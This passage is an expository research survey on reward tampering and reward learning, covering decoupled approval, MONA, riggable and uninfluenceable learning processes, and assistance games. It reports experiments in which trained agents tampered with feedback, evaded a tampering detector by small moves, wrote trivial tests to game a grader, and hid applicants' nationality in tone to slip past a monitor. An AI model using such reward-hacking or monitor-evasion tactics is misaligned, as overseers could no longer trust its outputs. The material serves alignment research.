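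Uesato and colleagues tested their agents there on an apple-collecting task. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They trained most agents for about 100 million steps, then measured each over 5,000 episodes.

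| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

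The comparison agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% measures how often an agent disturbs them without any incentive. Most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to immediate approval, before any decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered with the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed much of this tampering.

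The detector reliably caught tampering in a standard agent that it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and it escaped detection in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents, by contrast, did well with an approver that did not check for tampering.

These results come from two training runs per agent (three for the standard agent, whose tampering rate varied by 20%). No people took part. The approver was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, so its advice was good and the agent could not charm or tire it. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the agent never carried out, which is harder than judging actions they have just seen.

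The proof covers only corruption that raises or lowers all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They name "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings, as an exception. Persuading somebody that they like being persuaded would be one example. Lasting changes in taste are a similar problem, because they alter which actions a person prefers, not just how generously the person rates them. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward in the assistant example by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", so their definition of corruption already assumes an answer to whose judgement counts.

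### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, brought the same idea to language models. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They separate hacks that take a single action from hacks that need several, where an early step prepares the ground for a later payoff. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", aims only at the second kind. For each step, the agent maximises

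$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not reinforce earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, though it still has one on the approval it is about to receive.

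Their first experiment asked a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on hidden, thorough tests. The MONA agent was rated the same way at each step and earned less measured reward, but it wrote better programs. The pattern held over ten training runs per method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer", and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

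In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent never mentioned it but still scored higher than is possible without that information. It had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

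The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run the researchers reversed its sign by mistake, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The experiment shows a two-step hack that MONA prevents, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide the information.

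In a third test, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small board. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box first, then drop both boxes and collect two rewards. Fully myopic training did not produce this trick, which appeared more often as the agent's horizon grew. The approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the designers had to know the desired behaviour in advance. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with heavy noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

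A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no usable comparison. Ordinary training was supposed to teach the agents to collude over several auctions. They tried ways to collude, but then settled into the same honest bidding as under MONA.

### Where the approval comes from

The result depends heavily on how the overseer arrives at the rating. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly more objective method. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The hidden signalling came back, with the agent learning to write descriptions in a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality without being asked.

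They conclude that approval should express whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not depend on how it turns out. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the job. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, and their main experiments used this kind of rating. The least restrictive overseer watches the whole episode and rates each step by the final result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

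This is an unusual thing to ask of a supervisor, since people normally improve their judgement by looking at results. It also limits what the agent can achieve. If the approval equals the value of the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If it equals the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert. But the agent will rarely learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

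MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, including sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. It also does not guarantee that longer hacks won't occur, even with perfect optimisation. A first step that scores well for other reasons may happen to set up a hack, and a model may have picked up habits elsewhere that the reward does not encourage.

Little work has measured how much approval can depend on outcomes before the hacks return. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to study this on the small board. In the data released by the MONA team, the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, built from two classifiers, one estimating how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour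 and the other how likely it is to belong to a hack. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this result to too little training. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and an agent that has barely learned to move boxes has had little chance to learn to block the camera. It is still unknown whether a well-trained agent would exploit a learned approver.

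### Clickbait and the short horizon

A short horizon is not safe in itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A recommender can show its user clickbait or ordinary posts. Clickbait earns more reward at once, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers all later rewards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives a reward of 10 for clickbait and 8 for an ordinary post, while a disillusioned user gives 3 and 2. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait in either case. Over ten steps it earns 10 + 9 × 3 = 37, and the user is disillusioned for nine of them. Showing only ordinary posts would have earned 80. Over two steps, an ordinary post followed by clickbait earns 18 and clickbait twice earns 13, so a recommender that looks two steps ahead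 starts with the ordinary post. A recommender with a shorter horizon still changes its user, but it doesn't take into account the reward it will lose as a result. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon also has risks. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so an agent trained on shorter episodes can't try them. Others lower reward at first and raise it only slowly later, so they are worthwhile only if the agent's horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person with two possible reward functions, where the agent can cause an irreversible switch from the first to the second. Suppose the agent scores each step by the function the person holds at that step. If the average reward attainable after the switch is higher than the best attainable without it, every optimal policy influences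 the person once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes some reasons to influence people and creates others, and which effect is larger depends on the application.

The clickbait example counts against combining short horizons with immediate reward, but it counts less against approval given with foresight. An editor who rated each recommendation in advance, and who knew what clickbait does to readers, would rate it low, and a one-step agent trained on those ratings would show ordinary posts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender described earlier, which earns reward for an uninfluenced user's predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA with the immediate reward removed. In both arrangements, the rating comes from someone other than the person whom the recommendation is changing. If readers supply the approval themselves, by clicking or rating on the spot,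 the one-step recommender goes back to showing clickbait.

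## Requiring that the agent cannot steer what it learns

The current-reward rule and immediate approval both change what the agent maximises. Armstrong and colleagues instead restrict the learning process $\rho$, so that the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Their agent still scores its whole history by the reward function it ends up with. They call a learning process unriggable if no policy can change its average result, and uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let an agent deliberately learn the wrong thing.

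### Looking at a coin and turning it over

Armstrong introduced the paper in a 2020 post, *Learning and manipulating learning*, with the example of a coin that someone has tossed and nobody has seen. If it shows heads, the correct reward function is $R_H$, and if it shows tails, $R_T$. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal chances, while an agent that doesn't look keeps both at probability one half. Either way, the probability the agent ends up assigning to $R_H$ is one half on average.

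If the agent can also turn the coin over, it can make either function certain, as it prefers. This breaks conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the current probability of a claim must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to assign after seeing the evidence.

To apply the rule to reward functions, we need to average them. A half-and-half mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ is itself a reward function, which gives each history the mean of its two scores. After a complete history, the expected learned reward function is therefore

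$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

A process is unriggable for a prior $\xi$ if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards, the average

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same under every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. Since the average does not depend on the policy, it also gives the process a definite expectation $e_\rho(h_m)$ partway through an episode. For any action $a$ the agent might take next,

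$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o)$$

This makes the expectations a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. The gambler can choose which bets to make and how much to stake, but can't make the money grow on average. Similarly, the agent can choose which questions to ask, but none of them will move its reward function in a foreseeable direction.

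The condition also removes some of the household robot's difficulties. In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, Armstrong replaces the levers with an owner two steps east of the start, who has already decided between cooking and washing. The robot thinks the two are equally likely. With the same penalty of 0.05 per step, walking to the owner and then doing the requested task is worth either 0.75 or 0.25, for an average of 0.5. Cooking without asking is worth 0.45. If the robot has already cooked, it can no longer justify the meal by visiting the owner, because the answer is equally likely to make the meal worthless or give it full value. The robot can count half the meal's value immediately, so Q-learning works again.

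### Learning a fact about the environment

Unriggability is a condition on averages, and a process can meet it without learning about anything in particular. The definition of uninfluenceability requires there to be something to learn about. It uses a second rule, $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions according to the environment $\mu$ alone. The process is uninfluenceable if some such $\eta$ reproduces it for all histories and reward functions:

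$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent's actions cannot change the environment, which determines the reward function. The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in.

Such a process is automatically unriggable. By Bayes' rule, the probability the agent expects to assign to each environment later must equal the probability it assigns now, whatever it does in between. The same holds for the reward functions attached to those environments.

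Procedures that sound like careful learning can fail both conditions. Armstrong imagines an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom always lies. The designers tell it to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is 99% sure, to accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to deliver. It then has a reason to stop investigating before it reaches 99%, or to force the red guard to say "death".

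If the AI instead questions one guard at random and accepts the answer, it learns properly, but what it learns is cruder. The answer "cake" rules out the cases where the guard is truthful and the wish is for death, or where the guard lies and the wish is for cake. The choice of guard has to be random because the two guards always contradict each other, so an AI that could predict their answers and choose which guard to ask would be choosing its own reward.

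### Three beliefs about the parents

The same rule for learning from parents can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes beforehand. Suppose the child believes the mother would answer "banker" with probability $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$ and the father would with probability $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{DB})$. The child cannot rig the result if these are equal, which happens exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so that $P(\mu_{BD}) = P(\mu_{DB})$.

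| Child's belief | "Banker" from the mother | "Banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree ($\xi_1$) | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Parents answer independently ($\xi_2$) | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" ($\xi_{BD}$) | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. The child can learn which of these two worlds it lives in by asking either parent.

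If the parents answer independently, no $\eta$ can reproduce the process. Suppose one could. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the environments $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the process gives $R_B$ probability 1. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both do, so $\eta$ must give $R_B$ probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the process gives $R_D$ probability 1. By the same reasoning, $\eta$ must give $R_D$ probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$, which is impossible because it already gives $R_B$ probability 1 there.

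In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a parallel with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. In $\mu_{BD}$, asking the father instead of the mother changes the answer from banker to doctor, and in $\mu_{DB}$ it does the reverse. The two effects cancel only because the child cannot tell which world it is in.

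The cancellation is fragile, as Armstrong points out in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021). Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns from it that she is 80% likely to say "banker", while the father's chance stays at 50%. The child can then steer towards banking by asking her. This problem does not arise if the parents agree for a reason, such as having talked it over, because the child then learns as much from a diary about one parent's answer as about the other's. Armstrong concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable whatever true information the agent receives.

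Whether a process is riggable also depends on the available actions. In the one-round version, a child who knows that both parents will say "doctor" cannot rig the process. The gridworld adds the option of not asking, which keeps $R_B$ at one half and makes the process riggable. This is how the agent that avoided both parents got its preferred result.

### An agent that asks the nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the gridworld with parents who answer independently. The agent's best policy by its own measure is to ask the father, because he is closer, and then fetch the money or the stethoscope. This policy earns 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, so its nominal value is 5.2.

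The experimenters had decided in advance that the mother's answer was the correct one. She disagrees with the father half the time, and the agent then fetches an object that is worth nothing by her standard and still pays 0.3 for its steps. Its true value is

$$\tfrac14 (9.7) + \tfrac14 (0.7) + \tfrac12 (-0.3) = 2.45$$

An agent that learned only from the mother would walk farther and earn either 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. The standard agent therefore gives up more than half the attainable value to save two steps.

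The figure of 2.45 depends on the mother being the authority. If the experimenters had chosen the father, the standard agent's true value would have been the full 5.2. Nothing in $\rho$ favours either parent, so an agent that treats them as interchangeable is following its learning rule correctly. The problem is that the rule accepts any answer as final. Another of Armstrong's examples shows this more clearly. In it, the household robot can consult an infant as well as its owner. The infant answers at random but is one step closer, so the robot asks the infant and does whatever it says. The process is unriggable because both answers are equally likely from either source.

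### What unriggability guarantees

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Such an agent would not accept a penalty to hear the mother's answer, as the child did.

To see why, suppose its best policy $\pi^*$ did sacrifice reward to another policy $\pi$. For each reward function $R$ that the agent could learn, choose a threshold $g(R)$ above anything $\pi^*$ could score and below anything $\pi$ could score. For a mixture of reward functions, use the same mixture of their thresholds. An agent following $\pi$ then always scores above the threshold of whatever it learns, and one following $\pi^*$ always scores below it. In an unriggable process both policies learn the same function on average, call it $\bar e$, so their average thresholds are equal too:

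$$V(\pi) > g(\bar e) > V(\pi^*)$$

This makes $\pi$ the better policy, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ was best. The proof fails in the child's case because the two policies face different thresholds. We could set the thresholds at 9.5 for $R_B$ and 0.5 for $R_D$. Asking the mother then scores 9, just below its threshold, and asking the father scores 1, above its threshold, but the child still prefers to ask the mother.

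Armstrong and colleagues call this a "mild positive". It excludes only policies that are certain to do worse under every reward function the agent could learn. It allows both the robot that consults the infant and the agent that asks the nearer parent.

An affine relabelling of a learning process keeps the pattern by which the process responds to evidence but replaces the reward functions it chooses between, in a way that preserves mixtures. They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling makes its optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

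The proof builds the bad case directly. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different reward functions on average, say $R_1$ and $R_2$. The relabelling gives them these scores:

| | Score after $a$ | Score after $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled $R_1$ (learned after $a$) | 1 | 2 |
| Relabelled $R_2$ (learned after $a'$) | −1 | 0 |

Under both functions, $a'$ scores 1 more than $a$. But the agent, like the child, compares scores from different functions, which here are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $a'$. Every other course of action also scores 0, so the agent takes $a$.

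A designer who tests a riggable process and sees nothing wrong has learned only how the agent behaves with the reward functions tested. If banking and medicine were equally easy to succeed at, a child who could choose its career by choosing a parent would have no reason to favour either. But the child could still rig the process, and might do so if the rewards changed.

### Repairing a riggable process by arithmetic

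Since unriggability is a condition on averages, a designer can impose it by adding a correction to whatever the agent learns. Armstrong and colleagues start from a default policy and the reward function that the agent would expect to learn by following it. Whenever another action would shift that expectation, they add a compensating term to the learned function:

$$T(h_m a) = e(h_m) - \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e(h_m a o)$$

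Here $e$ is the expectation under the default policy, and the first term on the right already includes any earlier corrections. The corrections restore the martingale property one step at a time, moving forward through the episode.

Their example has two actions. Action $a$ makes $R$ the reward function whatever happens. After action $a'$, a fair coin chooses between $R$ and $R'$. The agent can rig this process, because $a$ yields $R$ and $a'$ yields $\frac12 R + \frac12 R'$ on average. With $a$ as the default, the correction for $a'$ is $\frac12 R - \frac12 R'$. If the coin picks $R'$, the agent now learns $\frac12 R + \frac12 R'$. If it picks $R$, the agent learns

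$$\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$$

The average of the two is $R$, as required, and the process is unriggable. But the second function has a negative weight on $R'$. Suppose $R$ counts clean rooms and $R'$ counts unbroken vases. If the coin picked clean rooms, the agent would lose half a point for every intact vase, so it would have a reason to break them. Nobody in the example wants broken vases, and the original process could never have produced a reward for them.

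The repair is blunter when the parents are known to disagree. If asking the mother is the default, the correction for asking the father is $R_B - R_D$. When the father says "doctor", the process adds this correction to $R_D$, and the child learns $R_B$. The child can no longer rig the outcome, but only because the father's advice no longer affects what the child learns.

### The equivalence theorem

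Armstrong and colleagues show that every unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments. In the equivalent process, the agent sees each observation with the same probability as in the original, and after every complete history it learns the same reward function on average. The value of a policy depends only on these averages, so the optimal behaviour is the same.

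The construction treats an environment as a complete list of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. It starts with the reward function the agent expects before it has seen anything, then adds the shift in that expectation that each response on the list would cause, including responses to actions the agent never takes. The total is the environment's reward function. Because the expectations form a martingale, the shifts for any one action average to zero over its possible responses. When the agent takes one action and sees the response, the shifts for the other actions still average to zero, leaving only the shift it observed.

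For the parents who answer independently, the starting point is $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds $\frac12 R_B - \frac12 R_D$, and hearing "doctor" subtracts it.

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Reward function of that environment |
|---|---|
| Banker, banker | $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$ |
| Banker, doctor | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ |
| Doctor, banker | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ |
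| Doctor, doctor | $\frac32 R_D - \frac12 R_B$ |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in the first or second of these environments, and the average of those two environments' reward functions is $R_B$. This avoids the earlier contradiction because the new process has to match only the average. The solution is not unique, since assigning $2R_B$ to the first environment, $2R_D$ to the last and zero to the other two works just as well. This makes it hard to regard any of these functions as the true one.

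Armstrong's 2021 post constructs an equivalent process in a different way. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The ghost's opinion alone now determines the reward, and the child hears each answer with the same probability as before.

The ghost keeps the reward functions simple but changes what would have happened otherwise. A child who has heard "banker" from an independent mother should think the father might as easily have said "doctor". With the ghost, he would certainly have said "banker" too. Armstrong's earlier definition, in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, does not allow this change, because it requires the new environment to be counterfactually equivalent to the old one. According to *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, two environments are equivalent in this sense if they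 assign the same probabilities to what the agent would have seen had it acted differently. Under that definition, if an agent can either wait for a person's verdict or generate one at random, and it learns from both, its learning process is not uninfluenceable, even though the odds of each verdict are the same either way.

The stricter definition still allows ordinary uncertainty. Armstrong (2018) showed in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that, for any finite number of turns, an environment with hidden states and chance events is counterfactually equivalent to a deterministic one whose only uncertainty is about the starting state. A designer may therefore treat chance as ignorance of the starting state, but may not merge two independent opinions into one.

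The 2020 theorem sometimes needs environments that could not exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and then sees both answers, though only the chosen parent's counts. The child then knows which of the four original environments it is in. If the parents disagree, the same environment has to yield $R_B$ after one choice and $R_D$ after the other. The theorem still holds, but only with twelve additional environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Across all sixteen environments, the effects of these impossible changes cancel, so the child makes every observation with its original probability.

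### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the weakness of unriggability with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays White and learns $R_W$, which is 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays Black and learns $R_B = 1 - R_W$ (in this example, $R_B$ refers to Black, not to banking). Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions, so that it learns $R_B$ on heads and $R_W$ on tails. The swap doesn't affect which side it plays.

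The process is unriggable because each function has probability one half with or without the swap. The agent will still swap, because it is then always rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If we ignore draws, an agent that can win half its games scores 0.5 on average without the swap and close to 1 with it. The person who set up the game wanted a chess player, but the agent tries to lose every game.

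The stronger condition does not exclude this, because the equivalence theorem applies to every unriggable process, including this one. The derivation that follows uses Armstrong and colleagues' method but is not from their paper, which does not carry out the construction for chess.

Let an environment fix how the coin would land if the agent left its goal alone, and how it would land if the agent swapped. This gives four environments, each with probability one quarter. Before the toss, the expected reward function is $\frac12 R_W + \frac12 R_B$, which equals the constant $\frac12$. Each of the two coin results then shifts it, by $R_W - \frac12$ or by $R_B - \frac12$. Adding both shifts gives:

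| Coin without the swap | Coin with the swap | Reward function of that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | $2R_W - \frac12$ |
| Tails | Heads | $2R_B - \frac12$ |
| Heads | Heads | $\frac12$ |
| Tails | Tails | $\frac12$ |

The reward function now depends on the environment alone, so the process is uninfluenceable. To check that it matches the original, suppose the agent swaps and sees heads. It must be in the second or third environment, and the average of their functions is

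$$\tfrac12 \left(2R_B - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = R_B$$

The agent is playing White and wants Black to win, just as before. The other three combinations of action and coin also give the original results, so all histories keep their old values and swapping remains optimal.

The swap no longer changes the agent's goal, but it changes which side the agent plays. In the second environment, the goal is a win for Black whatever the agent does. Without the swap, the coin lands tails and the agent has to win as Black. If the agent makes the swap, the coin lands heads, and it can play White and lose on purpose. Under the rewritten process, this is an efficient way to pursue a fixed goal. The agent has not steered its learning, but it is learning how a coin would land under each of two actions, and no designer would choose to judge a chess player by that.

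The result depends on including the first two environments, in which the swap affects the coin. These are at least conceivable because the agent acts before the toss. If the coin had already landed under a cup, they would be as impossible as the parents' changing letters. With only the last two environments, the argument used for the independent parents shows that the chess process is influenceable, because when the coin is certain to land heads, the agent learns $R_W$ without the swap and $R_B$ with it. The verdict on the same agent and the same behaviour therefore depends on which environments the designer includes in the model.

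### Choosing the fact

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still useless, even if the model contains no impossible environments. In "Reward function learning: the learning process", Armstrong notes that a rule that never learns anything is uninfluenceable. The same is true of a rule that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite, and of a rule that consults only the infant.

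A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* takes the point further. It describes a process that assigns probability 1, after every history, to a reward function that measures how much the teacher smiles. The agent cannot rig this process, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end and recommends models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, as Everitt and colleagues' diagrams do.

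The example is sound, but it shows a gap in the condition rather than an error. Unriggability and uninfluenceability concern only which reward function the agent learns. An agent rewarded for smiles gains by changing the person's state instead. The same is true of any agent whose reward depends on how people feel, however it acquired that reward function.

There may also be no fact about a person's values that is settled before the agent acts. Readers argued about this under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*. One held that a person's ultimate values are implicit in the algorithm their brain runs, and so exist before any behaviour an agent could influence. Another distinguished narrow preferences, such as wanting a pleasant time now, from preferences about how the universe should be in the long run. This reader argued that the second kind becomes coherent only through reflection and does not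 yet exist when the agent starts. If that is right, a designer could meet the condition for an assistant that tidies a house, but for larger aims would have no fixed preferences to refer to without also specifying how the reflection should go.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that their conditions require designers to settle a great deal in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" needs definitions of "parent" and "asking" that an agent cannot stretch, and they leave that problem open. A designer who wants to meet the conditions has two main candidates for the fact the agent should learn. One is the reward function the person already has in mind, and the other is the one the person would have taught if the agent had followed a fixed default policy.

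## Treating the reward as a fixed unknown

In direct learning, the agent tries to learn the reward function that the person already has in mind before the agent acts, and everything the person says or does is evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues model this by replacing the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$ in their diagram with $D_t$, the data the user provides at time $t$. All rewards depend on the intended reward $\Theta_*$, which the agent never sees. A correction changes only what the agent believes about $\Theta_*$. Since no action can change $\Theta_*$ itself, the learning is uninfluenceable by construction.

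### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this view into a two-player game to address two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee could end up wanting coffee itself, when its goal should be to get people what they want. Second, the usual method assumes that people act efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to take over making coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

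An assistance game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$ consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to each player. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward if the true parameter is $\theta$. At the start, chance draws a state and a $\theta$ from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$, which then stays fixed. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They share one payoff,

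$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot never reads the reward as a number, and has to infer it from what the human does.

Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither teaching nor learning is an explicit objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, which treats the person as an outside source of ratings. A model trained on ratings can get more reward by fooling the rater, but fooling the human in an assistance game gets the robot no extra reward, because the reward depends on $\theta$.

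### Planning over beliefs

Cooperative games in which each player knows something the other doesn't are extremely hard to solve in general. An assistance game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information and only one player has it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem for a single decision-maker.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says what to do for each possible $\theta$. The human follows the rule. Since the coordinator knows the rule, the human's action reveals something about $\theta$, and Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

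$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, \theta)$$

The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent plans without seeing the whole state. Each hidden state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. If the robot will receive no further evidence, it should maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by its belief.

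The robot's belief update depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with other preferences, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example in which the human sometimes does best to wait. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but the robot knows that she would have picked up tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it can rule soup out.

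The coordinator is a device for the proof. Real people do not agree on a complete code with a machine beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players this way is infeasible.

### Giving up a little reward to teach

Their office-supply example shows why a good teacher departs from natural behaviour. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. At first, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

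Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this behaviour infers only that $\theta$ is below one half. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

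Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An algorithm played the human. The robot learned a better reward function when the algorithm chose informative demonstrations than when it chose efficient ones. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

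### Turning choices into evidence

To learn from anything a person does, the agent needs a likelihood, which states how probable each action is for each possible reward function. The usual choice assumes that people take better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a; \theta))$$

$Q(a;\theta)$ is the total reward that action $a$ leads to if the person's reward parameter is $\theta$. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always chooses the best action when $\beta$ is very large. Researchers call a person who chooses according to this model Boltzmann-rational.

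In the navigation task, the robot learned best when it expected moderate noise in the demonstration. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so it could not tell them apart.

Everitt and colleagues stress that the designer has to supply this likelihood. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the rewards it produces, so it has no data with which to check how they relate to what people say. (What happens when the likelihood is wrong is the subject of a later section.)

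### Asking parents who can be wrong

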